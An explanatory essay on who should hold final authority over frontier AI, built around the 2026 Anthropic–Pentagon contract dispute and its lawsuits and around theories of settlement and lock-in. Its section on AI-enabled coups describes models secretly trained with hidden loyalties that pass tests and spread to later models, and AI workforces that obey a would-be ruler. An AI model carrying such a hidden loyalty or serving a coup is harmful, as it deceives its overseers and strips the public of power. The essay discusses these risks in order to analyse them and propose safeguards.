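# Will AI force a decisive settlement of who governs powerful technology?

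## What it would mean to settle who governs AI

AI governance consists of the laws, contracts, institutions and habits through which people decide who may build AI systems, who may use them, and for what. Much of it deals with familiar matters such as privacy, copyright and product safety. A decisive settlement would answer the more basic question of whose decision stands when a company, a government and the public disagree about what a very powerful system may do.

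The question concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few private companies build. Public money drove the earlier technologies that mattered most to American power, including nuclear physics and the internet. By contrast, Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

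Governments have come to treat AI models as strategic assets. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried compares the models' new status to that of advanced computer chips, which states guard for military reasons. Yet the companies that build the models and the governments have not agreed on who has the final say. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over this in early 2026, and Segal says the choice between firms and the state "remains to be answered".

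### Three contests that people run together

People who talk about "who controls AI" usually mix up three contests. A clear win in one can leave the others unsettled or make them worse.

Companies compete with states for control of AI. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman asks whether a state is still sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology. In China this contest looks largely over. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, even where its interests differ from those of technology firms. Elsewhere the contest continues. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law, suggests that the division between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West.

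States also compete with each other, and much of that rivalry is over compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute requires specialised chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much each country has. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15. This leaves everyone else dependent, and *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes access to models, chips and compute as a lever of statecraft. Europeans experienced this in June 2026, when an order from Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Open-weight models reduce this dependence somewhat, because their makers publish the trained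 parameters for others to run and modify. CIGI's example is Kimi K2.6, a free Chinese model that briefly led the open-weight rankings in April 2026.

Another division is between the people who control AI, in companies or ministries, and everyone else. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make the important choices in private and are not accountable to voters for them. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre building. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly argues that a few firms are in effect writing the rules, and that the people who live under those rules can neither leave nor object.

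What a settlement would mean depends on which contest a writer has in mind. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an American law blog, notes that "AI dictatorship" can mean at least three different things. One is a company so dominant that no state can regulate or resist it, which is what two of OpenAI's founders feared in 2017 when they discussed how much control to give Elon Musk. Another is a government that controls the all-powerful model. A remedy for the first can easily produce the second. Froman worries about the state's sovereignty, but also about whether the people stay sovereign if the state may use such systems without limit. A government that nationalised its AI companies, taking ownership or direct control of them, would end its dispute with them but might create a worse one with its citizens.

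### What would count as decisive

A settlement is an arrangement that assigns final authority over a matter and that the losing parties also come to obey. Laws, treaties and court rulings can all be settlements, and so can an understanding that nobody wrote down. Calling a settlement *decisive* is a stronger claim, and four tests bring out how much stronger:

- It assigns final authority. After it, people know whose decision stands when the parties disagree.
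- It binds the losers. Those who wanted a different answer comply, from conviction or because they have no choice.
- It comes within a few years, as opposed to emerging over generations.
- It is hard to undo. A change of government or a bad quarter does not reverse it.

Most regulation is not a settlement of this kind. In the United States, for example, Congress gave federal officials the power to set safety standards for new cars in 1966. The standards bound the losers, since carmakers that had fought the idea built their cars to them anyway. But they did not assign final authority, because Congress had the last word over what manufacturers could sell both before and after. They also did not arrive within a few years. Regulators first proposed airbags or something like them in 1969, but frontal airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models. And the rules were easy to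 undo. Regulators' demands led carmakers to fit 1974 models with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement that same year.

American roads still became much safer per mile driven, so failing the tests does not mean that a form of government has failed. Incremental adaptation, in which existing institutions make many small, correctable changes, fails the tests by design.

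The tests also make recent events in AI fairly easy to classify. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic took effect overnight and bound everyone, but were lifted within weeks through informal negotiations. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord technology executives signed at the White House in September names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord therefore leaves final authority roughly where it was.

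### Why AI might not go the way of cars

People who expect a more decisive outcome for AI usually argue from speed. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. A small lead could then become a large one before anyone else could respond. The process could eventually produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Segal reports that many leaders in the frontier companies think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and compute, while other researchers are more sceptical. If AI does speed up its own development, Segal adds, countries in the middle of the field may never catch up.

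That last possibility is a case of lock-in, in which a distribution of power or a set of rules becomes practically impossible to reverse. Car safety rules allowed decades of trial and error because a mistake in 1974 did not stop Congress from correcting it. Under lock-in, a mistake is never corrected, or is corrected only if the people who gained from it agree.

Speed and lock-in together create what political scientists and economists call the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Suppose a government could insist today on half the say over how a company uses its systems, but both sides expect the company to be strong enough in three years to take nine-tenths, whatever the contract says. The company may sincerely promise to stick to half, but the government knows it can rely on that promise for three years at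 most. The government therefore has a reason to seize control now, even if the resulting lawsuits and departures of engineers would leave both sides worse off than a split they both honored.

The same problem arises in the other direction. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that few clear rules limit the American government's power to punish AI companies. A company that gives in now therefore has little to hold the government to later. Goodwill on either side does not solve this, but an arrangement that removed the power to cheat later would. This is a large part of why some writers want final authority fixed early.

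### Constitutional moments and singletons

The best-known theory of how a society settles such questions comes from the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. In what he calls normal politics, factions pursue their interests within the existing rules while most citizens attend to their own lives. Very occasionally, a large part of the public joins a long argument about the rules themselves, and the outcome binds later generations even if nobody followed the formal procedure for amending the constitution. Ackerman calls such a period a constitutional moment. His main American examples are the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal.

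Ackerman describes five stages: signalling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. The civil rights era roughly illustrates them. The Supreme Court gave the signal in 1954 when it ruled against segregated schools, and the first key election on the matter followed in 1964. Richard Nixon began the consolidation after winning the presidency in 1968. A settlement that holds only while its supporters are in office has not yet decided much, so the test of whether it binds the losers applies at the consolidation stage.

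Balkinization's *Bruce 3.0* (2014) observes that "moment" is a misleading word in Ackerman's theory. Ackerman means an extended period of public deliberation. He once suggested it should finish within a decade or so, though the civil rights era took about twenty years. He later distinguished full changes of regime from smaller "constitutional solutions" and placed civil rights among the smaller ones.

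A deeper question is whether people have to know that they are in a constitutional moment. Ackerman's early volumes required the public to deliberate knowingly about fundamentals, but nobody in the 1930s had heard of his five stages. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* makes this objection and adds that such moments lack the certainty of a formal amendment. *A Moment for Pragmatism*, by a Stanford law professor, argues that Ackerman forces great legislation into the template of an amendment, and offers a more modest account called "pragmatic adaptation". If historians can identify these moments only afterwards, and even then disagree about which ones qualify, nobody in 2026 could be confident that AI is bringing one about.

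*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, uses the same phrase more broadly. It argues that AI obliges people to renegotiate the fundamental structures of society, because the changes could be radical and rapid, and because AI could make power less dispersed. Rulers now need millions of people to carry out orders, staff armies and keep an economy going, which gives ordinary people some power over them. AI systems that replace this labour would weaken that power.

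The sequence predicts upheaval, but not that anyone will assign final authority soon or for good. Its "structures" include informal norms and ideas of a good life as well as laws, and its writer expects renegotiating them to take years, decades or longer, with further revision after that. On this view, only the steps that keep deliberation possible have to happen quickly.

The extreme case is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone came to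 enforce on everyone else. Its inhabitants might still live as variously as the citizens of a liberal democracy.

By definition, a singleton assigns final authority and binds the losers. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies could also make one perpetually stable, which would be lock-in on the largest scale. A singleton could form quickly, through a sudden technological lead, or slowly, through centuries of convergence. It could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But if it went bad, nothing outside it could correct it, whereas when one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it or intervene.

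### Expecting a settlement and wanting one

Bostrom thinks that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he also says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A great deal of confusion about AI comes from treating the prediction that AI will force a decisive settlement as the same thing as a recommendation that people seek one.

Bostrom's paper predicts a settlement without calling for one. Austin comes close to the reverse. Austin wants a representative, transparent and accountable governance structure soon, but believes that financial and political incentives push all the actors toward unrestrained acceleration.

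The prediction that a settlement is coming and the case for seeking one depend on different evidence. Figures showing that a few firms hold most of the compute would support the prediction, but they would not show that a hurried founding decision would turn out well. A history of disastrous founding decisions would count against seeking a settlement, but it would do little to show that none is coming. The prediction does affect what advocates of a settlement have to defend. If one is coming anyway, the sensible argument is about its terms, but if it is avoidable, they also have to justify bringing it about.

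### Who holds which position

According to Fried, the American government increasingly regards frontier models as subject to sovereign authority, export controls and national security oversight. The companies call for regulation but want to keep some control over who uses their models and how. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. European governments have focused on regulatory oversight, strengthening their own industry and reducing their dependence on foreign suppliers.

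Other writers distrust both the companies and the state. Austin wants elected and accountable control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues for a federated system that civil society would set up, with local stewards and a right for users to leave. It cites practices already in use in Taiwan. Londono's priority is limiting the government.

The gradualist position goes back to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in the 1950s for making policy in small steps. Ramzanali and Lenhart are closer to the gradualists than to those who want a founding decision, but they want more than piecemeal fixes. They ask Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data. Bostrom expects final authority to end up in one place eventually, but does not say that it should. The Effective Altruism Forum sequence calls for a renegotiation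 that includes nearly everybody and could take decades.

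## The argument that a state cannot tolerate a rival company

The bluntest argument that AI will force a settlement came out of the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to this argument, a government can tolerate companies that are rich or uncooperative, but not one whose product rivals its own power to use force, so it has to subdue such a company while it still can. The quarrel began over two contract clauses, and the argument depends heavily on how much power those clauses actually gave Anthropic.

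### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the later lawsuits, described the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users got looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and kill targets with no human involved.

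Both limits were written policy that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see directly how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

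Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. He objected to surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law therefore did little to reassure him.

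The Pentagon also had two practical worries, according to Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, an essay by Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration. Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation, and its terms might apply to the military indirectly, through other contractors whose products ran on Claude. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes a news report of an incident that added to the first worry. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude. The executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected.

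On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be calling Claude a danger in one case and indispensable in the other.

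Amodei refused. On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Late that day, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified work, which until recently only Anthropic had done.

Hegseth's announcement could have shut Anthropic down, because the company rents its computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the official notice that followed in March was much narrower. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

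### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In the California case, Lin had described the dispute in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* as one about who decides what AI is safe to do, but her final judgment in August rested on narrower grounds. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the statute at issue did not apply, because it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

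The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

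In September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The two courts therefore disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review suggests the ruling might even cover a software supplier that can cut off customers who do not pay.

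On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

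There was no sign of a deal either. The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

Ball calls the dispute the first major public debate about where control over frontier AI should lie, but the courts did not answer that question. Lin ruled on retaliation and procedure, and the Washington judges ruled largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Congress could rewrite either statute next year. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has accepted the other's terms, so after nine months of conflict, final authority over military AI is about as uncertain as before.

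### Thompson's argument from force

Thompson wrote in the days after the blacklisting, while American forces were bombing Iran. His argument needs four premises:

1. Final authority belongs to whoever can enforce it. Thompson calls international law "fake" because nobody stands above states with the power to make them obey.
2. Some capabilities are strong enough to limit what even the United States can do. It could bomb Iran, but it cannot do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
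3. AI could become a capability of that kind. Amodei himself has said that selling advanced chips to China is a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that controls such a capability, and insists on the last word over its use, is building a power base that could rival the American military. No state will put up with that.

Thompson concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the U.S. government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

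Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he calls Hegseth's order an extreme measure. His argument is mainly a conditional prediction about how states behave when something threatens them. He says current models do not rival the American military.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion from the old idea that a state needs a monopoly on force. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that if a private militia can defeat the government, the government can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. This is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that wants full control of such a system is asking for something no state would grant. Smith, who counts Amodei as a friend, says Anthropic's only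 options are to submit to the nation-state or try to overthrow it.

Smith's argument would apply to every frontier company, including those that cooperate with the military. Thompson objects that Anthropic wants the final say over how others use its models, and a company could meet that objection by signing the Pentagon's contract. But it would still have the models and the engineers who understand them. If frontier AI is like a nuclear bomb, OpenAI's agreement to supply the military does not solve Smith's problem, just as a private owner of a warhead could not solve it by promising to lend the warhead to the air force. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has warned that the industry could bring nationalisation on itself if it takes away white-collar jobs and also refuses to work with the military.

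### Luckey's argument from elections

Thompson quotes and endorses a different argument from Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He says that limits that sound modest require difficult judgements, such as what counts as "autonomous" or whether an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast is there for defence. He thinks that in a democracy, someone voters can remove should make those judgements.

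This argument does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, and would apply equally to a company that sold radios to the army. Anthropic's ownership makes it somewhat stronger. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*, a commentary on the company's sale of shares to the public in November 2026, reports that a single share belonging to the seven founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the stockholder vote. Outside shareholders, let alone voters, could not overrule Amodei on the Pentagon.

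Still, the argument rests on the assumption that the limits took a decision away from elected government. Ball points out that the Biden administration agreed to them, and that the Trump administration reviewed and accepted them when it expanded the deal in 2025. A government makes its own decision when it signs a contract, and its successor can make a different one by ending the contract. Amodei offered to help end this one. Luckey's argument supports the Pentagon's right to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it does not show that a company must sell on the government's terms or give a reason to punish one that declines.

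The contract's weak enforcement also makes the point about definitions less persuasive. If Anthropic could not see what the military was doing, officers would in practice have decided for themselves whether a weapon was autonomous, and Anthropic could have objected only if it found out.

A more practical version of the complaint concerns reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He worries about the uncertainty created when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The majority in Washington shared this concern. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would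 alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic could not access the version already running on military systems, but it would train the next one. That is a good reason for an army not to rely on a supplier it distrusts, but it is a much smaller claim than saying that the supplier rivals the state.

### How well the premises hold

Thompson takes his first premise from relations between countries, where no authority stands above the parties, but Anthropic and the Pentagon are both subject to the courts. A judge with no troops struck down one of Hegseth's two designations, and when Michael defended the ban on television, he cited the court that had upheld the other. Thompson could fairly reply that courts are part of the state and that their orders ultimately rest on the same force. But then the state is not the same as the defence secretary.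 The premise survives but supports Hegseth less than it first seems to, because a company can accept the state's final authority and still win a lawsuit against one of its departments.

The second premise is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons, but North Korea also has territory, an army and a government that the United States cannot simply command. Anthropic has offices in San Francisco and relies on computers owned by other companies, which the US government can order to cut off its access. The Business Times puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute. Thompson himself observes that Hegseth's order would have "decimated" the company, which counts against treating it as a rival power today.

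Whether AI will become so powerful that this stops being true is a matter of forecasting, and Thompson offers little evidence of his own. He relies on Amodei's nuclear analogy, made in an interview about chip exports. One remark is very weak evidence of what AI will be able to do. The remark does count against Amodei, though, because someone who tells governments that his product is comparable to nuclear weapons has little reason to be surprised if they start treating it that way.

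Even very powerful AI gives a company little hold over a customer that can buy nearly the same thing from a competitor. Hegseth made this point when he mentioned his other suppliers, and OpenAI's deal came within hours of the deadline. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. It adds that no company's paid models have led for long, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

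But switching was slower than the announcements suggested. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran even after the talks had collapsed. In May Michael described Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws, as "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. So Anthropic probably had real leverage for some months, and may have had more over a task that its models did unusually well, but this was some way short of a veto over the American military.

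Competition is also a better reply to Thompson than to Smith. If five companies sell similar systems, none can dictate terms to the Pentagon, but all five may own something that Smith would classify as a weapon. He imagines this outcome, with a small group of AI "warlords" ruling over governments that survive in name only. A choice of sellers would not protect a state from that, because the danger would come from the systems the companies own, not from a refusal to sell them.

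### Ball's replies

Ball's essay mainly disputes the last premise, that a state must subordinate or destroy a company like Anthropic. He first argues that the company's behaviour was ordinary, because military contracts routinely restrict what the buyer may do. A telecommunications supplier may forbid the use of its equipment in certain countries, and the maker of a fighter jet may certify it only for certain conditions.

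Ball admits that the comparison is imperfect. "This jet is not certified above a certain altitude" is a technical warning, but "You may not fly this jet above that altitude" is closer to a policy, and he thinks the military probably should not accept terms of that sort. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a warning that the product did not work well enough yet. Its limit on surveillance was much nearer to a policy, since Amodei's complaint was that the law allowed too much. No law allows technical limits in military contracts while forbidding policy ones, and Ball thinks this is partly because the distinction is so hard to write into a statute.

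He also argues that the Pentagon could have got what it wanted by much milder means. It could have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why. It could then have advised contractors against accepting similar terms from their own suppliers, or changed its purchasing rules to ban such terms in classified work. Anthropic would have lost its military business without anyone having to call it a threat to the country.

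The appeals court did not accept a similar argument from Anthropic. It let stand Hegseth's finding that nothing less intrusive was reasonably available, partly because reviewing every system that used Claude would have been slow and uncertain. It also doubted that the label had done much harm, since investors reportedly valued Anthropic at over $900 billion by then. But the court was judging how far to defer to the military. Its ruling leaves Ball's practical point largely intact, because Thompson's argument requires the harsher measures to be necessary, not merely lawful. What the government did also supports Ball's point, since it cut Anthropic out of its war work without destroying the company or removing Amodei, which was neither of Thompson's two options.

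In his last reply, Ball warns against assuming that democratic control means control by the government, and this is his sharpest disagreement with Luckey. An elected administration could use AI to watch its critics, and it would be little comfort to them that no corporation had interfered. Ball is not neutral, since he joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but Lin's ruling gives his warning some weight. She found that this elected government had broken the law to make an example of a company that criticised it.

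His reply also does not give Amodei democratic authority. If voters cannot trust the defence secretary to decide how far the military may watch them, they have no obvious reason to trust an executive they never chose. Thompson and Ball both say the proper remedy is legislation, and the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders have also argued for writing the limits into law. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, whereas Anthropic's clauses protect nobody once the Pentagon switches suppliers.

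Such a law would be hard to pass. Ball thinks that "passing a law" has become close to a joke in American politics, and that people who want something soon use whatever other tool they can find. That helps explain how a question about surveillance of the whole population ended up in a software company's usage policy.

### Supervision as a third option

A state could also deal with powerful private firms the way the United States deals with banks. An American bank needs permission to operate. Government examiners inspect its books, and regulators can remove its managers, order it to stop a risky practice, or close it if it fails. The government does not normally own the bank, and it leaves most decisions about customers and loans to the bank's managers. The government clearly has final authority, yet banks regularly refuse business and sometimes sue their regulators.

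An AI company could operate under similar rules. It might need a licence to train the largest models and have to admit inspectors, and officials could remove its executives if it hid a dangerous capability. It could still turn down a military contract without anyone calling it an enemy. Thompson's first option treats accepting the state's final authority as if it also meant handing over every decision about how the government uses the company's models. Banks have accepted that authority without giving up anything like that much control.

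Smith might call supervision a form of submission, and in his terms he would be right. But "submit" covers everything from a licence to nationalisation, and those would make for very different countries to live in. Later in his essay, Smith asks why governments do not regulate AI agents as they regulate weapons, which is a question about what kind of submission to require. The binary choice holds up as a claim about who must have the last word, but it leaves out the range of policies a state could choose.

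Supervision has weaknesses too. Bank examiners have missed large dangers, most famously before the 2008 financial crisis, and AI changes faster than mortgage lending. Inspectors would need to understand systems that often surprise the companies' own engineers. Rules for the companies also wouldn't restrain the government that supervised them. An official could use a well-regulated company's AI for mass surveillance, so limiting surveillance would still require a law.

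On Smith's argument, this option also has a time limit. A supervisor can remove a bank's managers because the police will back the order and the bank cannot resist them. If an AI company became stronger than the state, it could refuse an inspector's order. The state would therefore have to establish powers of inspection and removal, and get companies used to obeying them, while it could still enforce them.

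## The argument that power must be shared before people lose their leverage

An AI company that became stronger than the police could ignore its supervisors. Ordinary citizens face a similar danger even if the government wins every dispute with the companies. People have political power partly because rulers need them, and AI may end that need. Writers who take this risk seriously want citizens to secure a lasting share of power while they still have something to bargain with.

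### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler's soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an order. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Most refusals are smaller, such as a strike or a leaked memo, but a ruler who expects them demands less.

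In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that even feudal lords depended on the people below them. A lord specialised in violence and couldn't grow his own food. He needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom gave those people claims on him in return. Industrial employers needed healthy workers who could read, which gave the rich a selfish reason to support public schools and hospitals.

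If AI and robots did all this work, that reason would disappear. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then clean the house and grow food on the family's land. The family no longer needs employees or customers, and it buys and sells so little that the state has almost nothing to tax.

The power to refuse might then pass to the owners of the machines. Carvalho thinks AI companies could withhold their systems from a country that relied on them, which would amount to a national strike.

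This argument depends on how far automation goes. An army that needs a tenth as many soldiers still depends on them, and each soldier's refusal counts for more. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk and cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who in 2023 expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. She worries about systems that can do nearly all valuable work, which nobody has built yet.

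### Coups with fewer accomplices

If a coup no longer needs thousands of willing people, more people can attempt one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen in *AI-enabled coups*.

- **Loyal workforces.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Eventually he can give an order that human officers would have refused, such as one to cancel an election.
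- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. The model behaves normally in tests, and the government installs it in its own systems. If AI also helps to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the use of far better AI than anyone else, and it helps them plan, break into computers, design weapons and persuade the public. Nobody has to tamper with the model for this to work.

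Each danger calls for a different safeguard. Military AI could refuse unlawful orders, outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and courts and legislatures could have AI systems as good as the president's. Hadshar favours the last safeguard and would give investigative journalists the same access. She thinks audits would help, but that narrow measures against one kind of plotter might improve another's chances.

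The safeguard against loyal workforces is complicated by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A robot soldier can refuse unlawful orders only if someone has trained it to judge what is lawful, and the appeals court in Washington has held that a company "manipulates" its model by training it to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, so training a model to refuse plainly illegal orders might still be acceptable under that reasoning, but would-be dictators usually claim that their orders are legal.

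### Losing influence without a coup

Hadshar also describes how people could lose power while elections continue on schedule. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that large technology companies supply, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters grow richer and are fairly content, but a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in, and shapes what everyone else reads and believes.

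The government in this story can neglect its citizens because its money comes from the AI industry. Hadshar compares it to oil-rich autocracies, which can fund themselves without taxing many people and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Qureshi doubted that people would give up political rights they had fought for over decades. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably not repeal the vote, but she thinks the vote could stop deciding anything important. That would require much tighter control over candidates than party insiders have had so far. Republican leaders, for example, could not keep Donald Trump from winning their party's nomination in 2016. Hadshar's scenario could happen only if controlling AI gives such insiders much more power over what voters see.

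She thinks the best objection to her view is that almost everyone would lose, including many of today's rich and the staff of AI companies that fall behind, so they ought to band together. She replies that events may move too fast, that people may not notice what is happening, and that a war or mass unemployment could distract them. Large returns on investments could also buy off many of the people best placed to resist. That last reply seems the strongest, because it applies even to people who understand the danger.

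In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any scheming. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they run on human work and choices. Firms and ministries replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper. A government that draws its revenue from automated firms then gives more attention to those firms, which lobby for rules that suit them. Anyone who holds back loses ground to a competitor, so the process can continue even if most participants dislike where it is heading.

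It is hard to show that such a loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between handing important decisions to AI, losing meaningful human control, and losing any realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is weak evidence of lost control, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the AI. Most city dwellers couldn't run a power station, but they can still vote out the government that regulates it. There are already many examples of people handing decisions to AI, but the claim that they will be unable to take those decisions back is still a forecast.

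Gradual disempowerment is also a weaker argument for a decisive settlement than the fear of coups. Safeguards against a coup would have to be in place before it happened, but a slow loss of influence has no obvious deadline. It could just as well justify decades of small corrections, as long as somebody keeps making them.

### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use an economic model to argue that nineteenth-century elites wanted to prevent unrest and revolution, and so gave the vote to people who would then tax them. This suggests that people's leverage consists of their ability to threaten revolt.

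In the version Acemoglu (2019) teaches at MIT in *Political Economy Lecture 8*, the rich govern and the poor can influence them only by threatening to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction µ of the economy's productive capacity. The poor then receive everything the remaining economy produces.

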